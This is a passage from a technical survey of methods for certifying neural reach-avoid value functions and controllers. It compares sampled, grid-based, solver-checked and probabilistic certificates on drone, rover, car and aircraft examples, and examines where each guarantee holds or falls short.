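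The main weakness is that a single bad region raises the threshold everywhere. To demonstrate this, Lin and Bansal stopped training the one-car network after 8,000 of the usual 100,000 rounds. Its errors were concentrated around one heading, but the certified set shrank at all headings. They then trained a second network to predict where failures occur, divided the states into ten groups by its output, and found a separate threshold for each group, which enlarged the certified set by 35 percent.

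Their later method allows some failures. For any threshold δ, it counts the failures k among N runs and solves the binomial sum for ε. For the three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, which proves that at least 99.974 percent of the set is safe at β = 10^−16. Requiring a batch with no failures gave 99.999 percent, but the certified set covered only 56 percent of the state space, compared with 81 percent when the 731 failures were allowed.

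Lin and Bansal also retrain V_θ on the outcomes of simulated runs, so that it ranks states by how well the policy actually performs. At ε = 0.0001, retraining enlarged the certified set by 2.3 percent for the three cars and by 9.6 percent for the rocket. It helped most in a reach-avoid problem, where the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones. There, no threshold on the original network met the required ε, while the retrained network gave a certified set that filled 19 percent of the state space.

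### Random errors and worst-case errors

Neither of these methods includes a disturbance, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. One could also sample disturbances at random, but the result would then hold only for random disturbances.

In the one-dimensional system x' = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), starting from x = 0.6 with u = −1, the constant disturbance d = 0.5 keeps the state from ever reaching the target. If d instead takes a new random value between −0.5 and 0.5 at every step, the disturbances mostly cancel. At step 184 the state then has a mean of about −1.5, midway between the target's edge at −1 and the constraint at −2, and a standard deviation of 0.125. Only about one run in ten thousand is outside that interval at that step. A sampled certificate would therefore almost certainly accept this start, although it lies outside the reach-avoid set.

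In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) found the same effect in a simulated lunar rover. The rover estimates its position and heading from camera images, and the error in this estimate can grow while the headlights are off. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every state on a grid. The estimated unsafe set settled after 1,000 runs per state, but it still missed many states from which some permitted sequence of errors causes a collision. For example, if a collision takes 20 errors in a row on the same side, only about one random run in a million produces them.

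They found the missing states with a worst-case method. Since the controller is fixed, they treated the estimation error as an opponent's input and solved for the worst error at every state on a grid. For a simple controller, the worst error can be found exactly, and the solution also gives the sequence of errors that causes each collision. For a neural-network controller, they first bounded its possible outputs, which keeps the result sound but makes the unsafe set larger. They also used the result to decide when the rover must switch its headlights on. The grid limits the method to a few state variables.

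Lin and colleagues' second example shows that a worst-case proof can still depend on samples. An aircraft taxis at 5 m/s, and a neural network estimates its position and heading from a wing camera. They prove that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the network's errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68 percent of the errors on a test set. If the network ran ten times a second and its errors were independent, almost half of all 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside these bounds. The proof would not apply to those runs, although the aircraft might still stay on the runway.

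### Sampling the width of the tube

Smith and colleagues keep Li and colleagues' formula for the certified lower bound but replace the Lipschitz tube with one measured from samples. They draw N pairs of nearby starting states, x̄₀ and x₀. For each pair, they simulate the learned policy from x̄₀, replay the recorded inputs from x₀, and note how far apart the two trajectories are at each step. The tube radius at step t is the largest of these distances:

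```
Δ*_t = max over pairs i = 1,…,N of  ‖x_t^(i) − x̄_t^(i)‖
```

These radii replace Δ_t in the formula. The method still needs the Lipschitz constants of r and c, but not of the dynamics, so it also works with a simulator whose equations are unavailable. The same radii apply to every starting state, and each later check takes a single run. This global certificate gives a set of states that engineers can compute before a flight.

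The local certificate is computed during the flight. If the current state lies outside the global set, the method finds the nearest point on that set's boundary, draws N states from a ball around it, and simulates the learned policy from each one. If a run fails, the method shrinks the ball until it excludes the nearest failed start, then draws a new batch. The guarantee requires a final batch without failures, but the published pseudocode also returns the last ball when it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

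The learned policy flies the drone when the current state is in either certified set. Otherwise, model predictive path integral control (MPPI) takes over. It starts from the learned policy's plan, simulates many random variations, and combines the best to steer the drone towards the nearest certified set, though it is not guaranteed to get there.

For the drone race, Smith and colleagues use ε = 0.1, β = 0.001 and N = 158 for both certificates. They say they chose this large ε to keep the number of samples small.

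They then simulated 500 random starts and counted how often the drone safely reached the gate before its opponent. The combined controller succeeded more often than MPPI with a safety filter, MPPI with penalties for unsafe states, and a standard reinforcement-learning policy with a safety filter. It also did better than MPPI alone, MPPI guided by the learned policy, the learned policy alone, and a version that kept the switching but replaced the learned policy with MPPI.

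With 500 starts, each success rate has a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The rates also don't test the certificates, because the fallback flies the drone whenever no certificate applies.

### How much narrower the tube gets

The drones' dynamics are simple enough to calculate what sampling gains. Take six independent double integrators, 12 state variables in total, with 0.1-second steps and starts within 0.1 of the nominal one. After 15 steps, the tube has these radii:

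| Tube | Radius |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz, with a disturbance of 0.1 m/s² | 0.43 |
| Lipschitz, no disturbance | 0.21 |
| True worst case, no disturbance | 0.20 |
| Largest of 158 sampled distances | about 0.18 |

Nearly all the narrowing comes from leaving out the disturbance, which Smith and colleagues do not model. Sampling itself reduces the radius only from 0.21 to 0.18, and the last part of that reduction occurs because the samples miss the worst directions.

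Sampling would help much more over 100 steps, where the Lipschitz radius without disturbance is 14.8 but no sampled distance can exceed the true worst case of 1.01. For linear dynamics, though, one can compute that worst case directly and keep a guarantee without exceptions. The sampled tube is therefore most useful for long simulations of systems that are nonlinear or have no known equations.

### What the global certificate guarantees

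Smith and colleagues state their global guarantee as a joint probability. With confidence 1 − β, a randomly drawn pair has probability at most ε of being both certified and outside the reach-avoid set. But a pilot wants to know how likely a certified state is to be outside the set, and that probability can be much larger.

Suppose a fifth of the sampled states pass the check. The guarantee allows wrongly certified states to make up 10 percent of all samples, which is half of the certified ones. If only a tenth pass, every certified state could be wrong without violating the guarantee. To limit the error among certified states to 10 percent when a fifth pass, ε must be 0.02, which takes 791 samples by the simple formula. Lin and Bansal avoid this problem by sampling inside the set they want to certify, so their ε is already a share of that set. The local certificate does the same for its ball.

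A second gap is that the proof goes from a bound for each step to a bound for the whole trajectory without a correction. Under the theorem, at most a fraction ε of new pairs are farther apart than Δ*_t at each step t. But the certified lower bound requires a trajectory to stay in the tube at every step until it arrives, and different pairs may leave the tube at different steps.

For a horizon of 30 steps, the tube has 31 radii, so the problem has d = 31 decision variables. At ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the simple formula requires about 758 samples instead of 158, and the exact binomial sum requires about 500. With 158 samples, the binomial sum guarantees only that at most about 30 percent of new pairs leave the tube at some step.

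The true share is probably much lower, because a pair that starts far apart tends to stay far apart. In the one-dimensional system without disturbance, the same pair has the largest distance at every step, so that one pair determines all 31 radii. The proof also works with few samples if we fix the shape of the tube in advance, with radii w_t, and measure only one number s, the largest ratio of distance to w_t over all pairs and steps. The tube with radii s·w_t then covers the whole horizon with d = 1, and 158 samples are more than enough.

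Even after both corrections, the global certificate covers the replayed inputs but not the feedback policy that the drone then uses. The local certificate comes from simulating that policy.

### Sampled states and the states met in operation

Both certificates apply to states drawn from the sampling distribution, which is usually uniform. A drone's policy, its opponent and the start of the race steer it into a small part of the state space, and the wrongly certified states could be concentrated there. If no state is more than M times as likely in operation as under the sampling distribution, the chance of meeting a wrongly certified state is at most Mε. At ε = 0.1, this bound reaches 100 percent when M is 10, so it guarantees nothing. At Lin and Bansal's ε of 0.0001, the bound is 1 percent when M is 100.

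Volume is also misleading for the local ball, which looks safer because it lies close to the current state. In 12 dimensions, the states within 76 percent of a ball's radius make up 3.7 percent of its volume. If the policy failed from all of these states, 158 random runs would still all succeed with a probability of about 0.3 percent, which is more than the chosen β. The guarantee therefore doesn't exclude this arrangement of failures, although it is unlikely.

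For a single known state, one simulation is enough because this model has no disturbance. Checking a neighbourhood is useful when the drone's state isn't known exactly. The samples should then match the distribution of likely errors in the state estimate, and ε would describe the risk at that moment.

### When to prefer which

The case for sampling is strongest when the system's equations are unknown, the horizon is long or the policy's reactions matter. A simulated run includes the policy's corrections, which a bound built from separate Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the policy ignores. Sampling can also tolerate a few failures that a worst-case method would have to exclude. If a Lipschitz constant can only be estimated from data, the worst-case bound that uses it has no firmer basis than a sampled one.

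The Lipschitz certificate covers every start in its ball and every disturbance within its bound, without assuming how often each occurs. This matters when an opponent chooses the disturbance, as in a race, or when the same error persists, as with a steady wind or a miscalibrated camera. Such cases can be almost absent from a random sample but common in operation.

Sampling requires many runs when failures must be very rare. Proving that the failure share is below one in a million at β = 0.001 takes 6.9 million runs without a failure, and this number grows in inverse proportion to the share. In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of runs by choosing the samples actively. Samples chosen this way are not independent, so the binomial sum doesn't apply to them directly. To obtain a probabilistic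 guarantee, the researchers adapt Pick-to-Learn, an algorithm that provides error bounds for supervised learning.

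## Bounding the value function from both sides

We can't use a lower bound on V_γ to prove that a state is outside the reach-avoid set, or that the learned value function V_θ is too high there. We need an upper bound on V_γ to prove that a state is outside the set, and a bound on the network's error to prove that V_θ doesn't exceed V_γ by much at any state.

### What an upper bound has to cover

One control policy is enough to prove a lower bound on the value function, but the proof must cover every disturbance. Any fixed strategy for the disturbance gives an upper bound if the proof covers every control input, because fixing that strategy can only raise the value that the controller can secure.

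In the one-dimensional system x' = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), the constant disturbance d = 0.5 is such a strategy, because no policy can reach the target against it from 0.5 or above. For a drone, the disturbance policy from training could serve as the strategy, but the proof would still have to cover infinitely many input sequences.

Tabbara and colleagues list the sequences for a simulated car that can only steer fully left, straight ahead or fully right. They simulate all 3^H input sequences of length H from one state and call the best score V_H. No later moment can score more than γ^{H+1} r_max, so

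```
V_H(x)  ≤  V_γ(x)  ≤  max{ V_H(x), γ^{H+1} r_max }
```

If a network's output at x exceeds the right-hand side, that output is provably too high. The largest reward is 0.5, so at γ = 0.7 the last term falls below 0.01 with H = 10, which requires 59,049 sequences. At γ = 0.96, getting below 0.01 requires H = 95 and about 2 × 10^45 sequences.

### Two value functions on a grid

The main method of Tabbara and colleagues treats nearby states together, so it doesn't have to list sequences. It divides a bounded region of the state space into boxes, called cells, and counts every state outside the region as a failure. For each cell and each control input, it simulates one step from the cell's centre. If the cell's largest half-width is ε, all states in the cell land in a ball of radius L_f ε around the simulated point, by the Lipschitz argument behind the tube applied to a single step. Every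 cell that touches this ball is a possible successor.

The Lipschitz constants of r and c also give a lowest and a highest value of each function in every cell. The method then runs two Bellman iterations on the cells:

```
lower(s) = max over u of min{ c_low(s),  max{ r_low(s),  γ · min over successors s' of lower(s') } }
upper(s) = max over u of min{ c_high(s), max{ r_high(s), γ · max over successors s' of upper(s') } }
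```

The lower iteration uses the worst successor cell, and the upper iteration uses the best. The true next state lies in one of the successor cells, so V_γ lies between the two results throughout the current cell. The lower bound starts at min{c_low, r_low}, the score for stopping immediately, and never decreases. The upper bound starts at c_high and never increases. For γ below 1, both bounds are valid after every update, so the computation can stop at any time.

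The controller that comes with the lower bound applies the input stored for the current cell, so it reacts to the state, and different trajectories may arrive at different times. The certificate with replayed inputs allowed neither. Tabbara and colleagues don't include disturbances, but adding L_d ε_d to the ball's radius would keep the lower bound valid. With cells 0.002 wide, this version would certify starts up to about 0.3 in the one-dimensional system, while no replayed sequence can certify a start above −0.25.

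The grid also loosens the bounds. If a cell is among its own successors, the worst case is that the state stays there forever, so the lower bound can't be positive unless the cell lies in the target. For example, if the one-dimensional system has no disturbance, u can only be −1 or 1, and x ≥ 2 counts as a failure, then the reach-avoid set ends at 1, and close to 1 the state barely moves in one step. With cells 0.002 wide, the method certifies states up to about 0.8 as inside and states from about 1.2 as outside, and leaves those in between undecided.

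Merging 30 time steps into one shrinks the undecided stretch to between 0.993 and 1.007, because the state moves much farther in each step relative to the cell size. Tabbara and colleagues use a time step of 0.3 seconds for four of their five systems. A longer step also means fewer constraint checks. Their car moves 0.3 units between checks, so it could cut about 0.02 units into the round obstacle even when it is safe at both checks.

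To reduce the undecided region, the method splits each undecided cell along its longest side and recomputes the bounds. This concentrates the computation near the boundary of the set. In n dimensions, halving the width of the boundary cells multiplies their number by about 2^(n−1), which is 16 for five variables.

### When "outside" really means outside

The lower bound is valid for any finite selection of control inputs, because more inputs can only help the controller. The upper bound is valid only if the selection contains every input the controller has, since a car that cannot avoid a crash with three steering positions might avoid it with a fourth.

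In their experiments, Tabbara and colleagues restrict each controlled system to between three and nine inputs. Of their verdicts for the restricted car, only the "inside" ones still hold when steering is continuous.

They also prove that continuous inputs can be handled by dividing the input range into cells as well, simulating the centre of each, and enlarging the ball of successors by L_u times the half-width of the input cell. For their car, dividing the steering range into three cells would add 0.1 to a ball radius of 0.035. Thirty cells would add 0.01 but take ten times as many simulations.

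Discounting also keeps the test for "outside" from ever succeeding for the ferry that can float safely forever but never dock. V_γ is exactly zero there, and the upper bound on its cell shrinks by a factor of γ with each update but never reaches zero. The version with γ = 1 can classify this cell. Its upper iteration starts from min{c_high, r_high} and ends after finitely many updates with a bound of zero or less, but this bound is valid only once the iteration has finished. For the car, both versions classify the states similarly, probably because a car that can circle safely forever can also reach the target.

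### Deadlines for arriving and for failing

The lower iteration gives an arrival deadline of ln(v/r*)/ln γ steps for a starting cell with a positive lower bound v, where r* is the largest r_low on the grid. Until the system reaches a cell where r_low is at least as large as the lower bound, lower(s) ≤ γ · lower(s'), so the bound grows by a factor of at least 1/γ with every step. The bound can't exceed r*, so this growth can't continue past the deadline. The constraint margin is never smaller than the growing bound.

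On the car's grid, r* is about 0.43. If γ = 0.96 and the lower bound at the start is 0.1, the car arrives within 35 steps, or 10.5 seconds. If it has not arrived by step 20, its margin to the obstacle at that step is at least 0.23.

A negative upper bound limits how long any policy can go before failing. If the upper bound is −v, every policy scores −v or less at every moment. Discounting shrinks the target term towards zero, so at late moments only a constraint violation can keep the score that low. For the car, c is never below −1.3, so an upper bound of −0.1 means that every policy fails within 62 steps.

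Tabbara and colleagues tested these deadlines on a grid of 1.7 million cells. They simulated one random start in each of the 983,988 cells with a positive lower bound, and every run arrived by its deadline with the guaranteed margin. In the 458,296 cells with a negative upper bound, they tried every input sequence from nine starts per cell, and every run failed by its deadline.

### How many dimensions the grid can handle

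The refinement method ran on a laptop with 18 GB of memory. It classified these shares of the state space as inside or outside:

| System | State variables | Share classified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 97.7% | 292 s |
| Aircraft evading a pursuer | 3 | 88.0% | 1,301 s |
| Double integrator in the plane | 4 | 94.3% | 1,910 s |
| Bicycle model of a car | 5 | 11.5% | 64 s |

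The bicycle result is from the eighth refinement, because the ninth ran out of memory. The cells and their lists of successors take up that memory, so a faster processor wouldn't help.

On the three-variable car, Tabbara and colleagues compared their method, run on a single uniform grid, with ROCS 2.0, an established tool for synthesising controllers with guarantees. Their method took 2.7 seconds with γ = 1 and 2.9 seconds with γ = 0.96. ROCS 2.0 took 18 seconds at the same resolution and 1,443 seconds at a finer one, and certified a smaller part of the reach-avoid set both times. It also doesn't generally certify that a state is outside the set, but it accepts a wider range of tasks. The comparison covers only one system.

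### An error bound known in advance

Tabbara and colleagues also prove how close their bounds must come to V_γ. On a uniform grid, if the iterations have converged, each bound is within

```
2 L ε / (1 − γ)
```

of the true value, where L is the larger of the Lipschitz constants of r and c. For the car, L is √2, ε is 0.026 and γ is 0.96, which gives about 1.8. No state can have a value above 0.5, the largest reward, so an error bound of 1.8 can't separate positive values from negative ones. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 80 billion cells.

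The theorem doesn't apply to this run. It requires γL_f < 1, so that V_γ is Lipschitz continuous. Over a step of 0.3 seconds, Tabbara and colleagues use L_f = e^0.3, or about 1.35, so γL_f is 1.30, and the condition holds only for γ below 0.741. The theorem also requires that the system can't leave the gridded region, but the car can.

They therefore tested the theorem on a variant in which a car that leaves on one side comes back on the other, with γ between 0.3 and 0.7. In all 40 runs, the largest gap between the upper and lower bounds was 63 to 73 percent of the theorem's limit. So when the theorem applies, its formula gives a fair estimate of the largest gap in any cell.

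The computed bounds are sound even when the theorem doesn't apply. After a run, the gap between the upper and lower bounds in each cell also limits the error there, including at γ = 0.96. An engineer could check a network against these bounds cell by cell. But systems small enough to solve on a grid don't need the network, and for larger systems the error bound has to come from the network itself.

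### From the equation's error to the network's error

The contraction property limits the network's error in both directions at once, but each direction can also be proved separately. Suppose V_θ exceeds the right-hand side of the equation, B[V_θ], by at most δ everywhere, and let m > 0 be its largest excess over V_γ. Then

```
V_θ  ≤  B[V_θ] + δ  ≤  V_γ + γm + δ
```

so m ≤ γm + δ, and m is at most δ/(1 − γ). The false solution from the one-dimensional system, with the constant 0.1 above 0.5, shows that this bound can be exact. Its violation of 0.005 at γ = 0.95 allows an excess of 0.005/0.05 = 0.1, which is the actual error, since V_γ is zero there.

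If δ is zero, V_θ is nowhere above V_γ and is itself a certified lower bound. Such a function is called a subsolution.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove an error bound of this kind for systems in continuous time with a fixed end time T. Their value function V* solves a differential equation that runs backwards from a known function at T. If the network is off by at most ε_1 at time T and violates the equation by at most ε_2 everywhere, then

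```
|V_θ(t,x) − V*(t,x)|  ≤  ε_1 + ε_2 (T − t)
```

The error at time t is at most ε_1 + ε_2(T − t), where ε_1 bounds the error at the terminal time T and ε_2 bounds the error added per unit of time. The remaining time T − t multiplies the violation ε_2, as 1/(1 − γ) does in the discounted case, so keeping the same accumulated error over a horizon ten times as long requires a violation one tenth as large.

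### Searching for a counterexample everywhere

Solanki and colleagues use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas has a solution, to show that the violation stays below ε_2 everywhere. The solver searches for a time and a state at which the network's violation reaches ε_2. If it proves that there is none, the limit holds on the whole region, including between the training samples. Their solver, dReal, tolerates small numerical deviations when it reports a solution, so a counterexample may be spurious, but its proofs that none exists are exact.

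When the solver finds a counterexample, they continue training with a tenth of the samples near it, then run the solver again. They report this process for a double integrator, with two state variables, and a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons. The horizon is one second, and ε stands for the total error bound:

| ε | Further training | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | certified |
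| 0.27 | none | 22 s | counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | certified |
| 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | certified |
| 0.2187 | none | 237 s | counterexample |

Further training didn't bring the error below 0.2187, so 0.243 is the best certified bound. States in the set have negative values no lower than −0.5, so the error bound is almost half the largest magnitude a value in the set can have. Shrinking the initial set, a disc, by 0.243 in value would leave 51 percent of its area, and enlarging it by the same amount would give 149 percent.

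With the shifted network, states with V_θ below −0.243 are still certainly in the set, states with V_θ above 0.243 are certainly outside it, and the rest are undecided.

The proof covers the whole state space, but the solver searches only a bounded region. A trajectory that leaves this region enters states where the violation has no known limit. The bound is therefore justified only for states from which no trajectory can leave the region in the remaining time.

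The solver also limits network size, because every extra neuron makes the formulas longer. Networks for this kind of equation often have three layers of 512 neurons. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a related pipeline that certifies a safe set instead of an error bound. It uses gradient search to look for counterexamples and periodically attempts a proof by mixed-integer programming. The pipeline learns neural models of the closed-loop dynamics and the safety function from data, so its proofs also need a bound on the model error.

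### Pushing the error to the safe side

Because an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate, some methods train the network to stay below the true value. In their 2022 paper, Li and colleagues adapt conservative Q-learning, which penalises high values during training. In the idealised version, every Bellman update subtracts a constant λ. They prove that repeating this update converges to a function V_CQL with

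```
V_γ − λ/(1 − γ)  ≤  V_CQL  ≤  V_γ − λ
```

V_CQL is a subsolution, so every state where it is positive is in the reach-avoid set. The states in that set that it misses are mainly those that take a long time to reach the target. In the experiment with three carts, γ is 0.99 and the largest reward is 2. With λ = 0.05, a state that needs more than 367 steps (7.3 seconds) to arrive has a true value below λ, so V_CQL excludes it.

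The theorem describes the exact solution of the modified equation, not the trained network. With λ at 0, 0.01 and 0.05, runs from the learned sets succeeded 85.4, 88.4 and 91.3 percent of the time. The learned set for λ = 0.05 was 82.5 percent as large as the one without a penalty. The remaining failures could come from states wrongly included in the sets or from a poor policy. The three networks trained for different numbers of epochs, so the penalty may not explain the whole improvement.

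*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) does something similar in continuous time for finite-horizon avoid problems. It trains the network to satisfy an equation shifted by a margin ε, whose exact solution lies below the true value by at most ετ, where τ is the remaining time. It also proves the one-sided version of the error bound. If the network never exceeds the current safety margin and violates the equation in the dangerous direction by at most δ everywhere, it overestimates the true value by at most δτ.

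The structure of their network guarantees the first condition for any weights. Guaranteeing the second condition would require a search like the SMT solver's, and Givens and colleagues acknowledge that finitely many samples give only a probabilistic estimate of δ. In tests on systems with 3 to 13 state variables, their method classified fewer unsafe states as safe than the two methods they compared it with.

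The margin ε can also absorb model error, which makes it useful even when training succeeds. If the network satisfies the shifted inequality everywhere, it remains a subsolution for the real system as long as the model error changes the equation by no more than ε.

Jang and Xiao give another reason for one-sided training. Value functions often have kinks, for example where passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right. A function can satisfy the equation on both sides of a kink even if the kink is the wrong kind, and random samples almost never land on it. They prove that, for avoid problems without disturbance, a Lipschitz function that has the right final values and satisfies the equation almost everywhere is never below the true value, so any remaining error is on the dangerous side. The sine network of Solanki and colleagues is smooth and avoids this problem, but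 a check of a ReLU network would have to treat its kinks separately. Jang and Xiao use the subsolution property as a training target and don't claim that their trained network has it.

### Why convergence theorems are not certificates

*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) proves two theorems about DeepReach, both using a loss that measures the largest violation of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation instead of the average. The first is that networks with an arbitrarily small loss exist. The second is that if the loss of a sequence of networks goes to zero, the networks converge to the true value function, uniformly on every bounded region.

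An engineer with one trained network and a loss of 0.01 can't derive an error bound from either theorem, because the existence theorem doesn't show how to find the good network and the convergence theorem doesn't give a rate. Hofgard also assumes that the value function is smooth, which excludes the kinks just described. In practice, the largest violation over all states is itself estimated from samples.

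The work supports training on the largest violation as well as the average. Hofgard took a network trained for 16 hours on the average violation and trained it for five more minutes on the largest sampled violation, which noticeably reduced its maximum error in a two-aircraft collision problem. Solanki and colleagues add the largest violation to their training loss because a single bad region determines the error bound that the solver can certify.

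### Comparing the certificates

A controller can fail even if the value function is nearly right, so the error bounds on V_θ don't prove that the learned policy works. *Learning-Based Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Policies* (Badings, Koops et al., 2024) certifies the policy itself, for random disturbances with a known distribution. The method trains a second network, W, that is never negative, at most 1 at every initial state, and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state. Outside the target, wherever W is at most 1/(1 − ρ), it must also decrease on average by some fixed amount at each step. For the system to reach an unsafe state, W would have to rise from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − ρ) despite this average decrease, which happens with probability at most 1 − ρ. The policy therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least ρ.

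They check these conditions on a grid, using Lipschitz constants to cover the states between grid points. The constant for the decrease condition includes the factor L_π + 1, where L_π is the policy network's Lipschitz constant, so much of their work is on tightening the bounds on the networks' constants and refining the grid only where necessary.

Sampled certificates handle more dimensions but allow a small share of errors. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses Lin and Bansal's conformal method to raise the threshold on V_θ. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) extends sampling to worst-case disturbances. It simulates runs without disturbance, then worsens their scores by a known bound on how far a disturbance can push the vehicle off course.

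The table compares what each kind of certificate proves when it succeeds. The last column gives the largest number of state variables in the experiments described here.

| Certificate | About the state | About the policy | About V_θ | State variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube around replayed inputs (Li and colleagues' drone race) | the whole ball is in the reach-avoid set | the replayed inputs succeed | too low wherever the bound exceeds it | 12 |
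| Sets carried through the policy network (CORA) | every start in the initial set succeeds | the learned policy succeeds | nothing directly | 12 |
| Upper and lower bounds on a grid (Tabbara and colleagues) | inside, outside or undecided | a controller based on cells arrives by a deadline | too high or too low wherever it leaves the bounds | 4, or 5 with 11.5% classified |
| Equation error checked by a solver (Solanki and colleagues) | inside, outside or undecided | nothing | error at most ε_1 + ε_2(T − t) both ways | 2 |
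| Equation error estimated from samples (Givens and colleagues) | nothing certain | nothing | an estimate of the largest overestimate | 13 |
| Sampled runs (Lin and Bansal) | at most a share ε of the set is wrong, with confidence 1 − β | the learned policy succeeds from the rest | a threshold above which few states fail | 9 |
| Function that decreases on average (Badings and colleagues) | success with probability at least ρ from every start | the learned policy achieves this probability | nothing | few, because it needs a grid |
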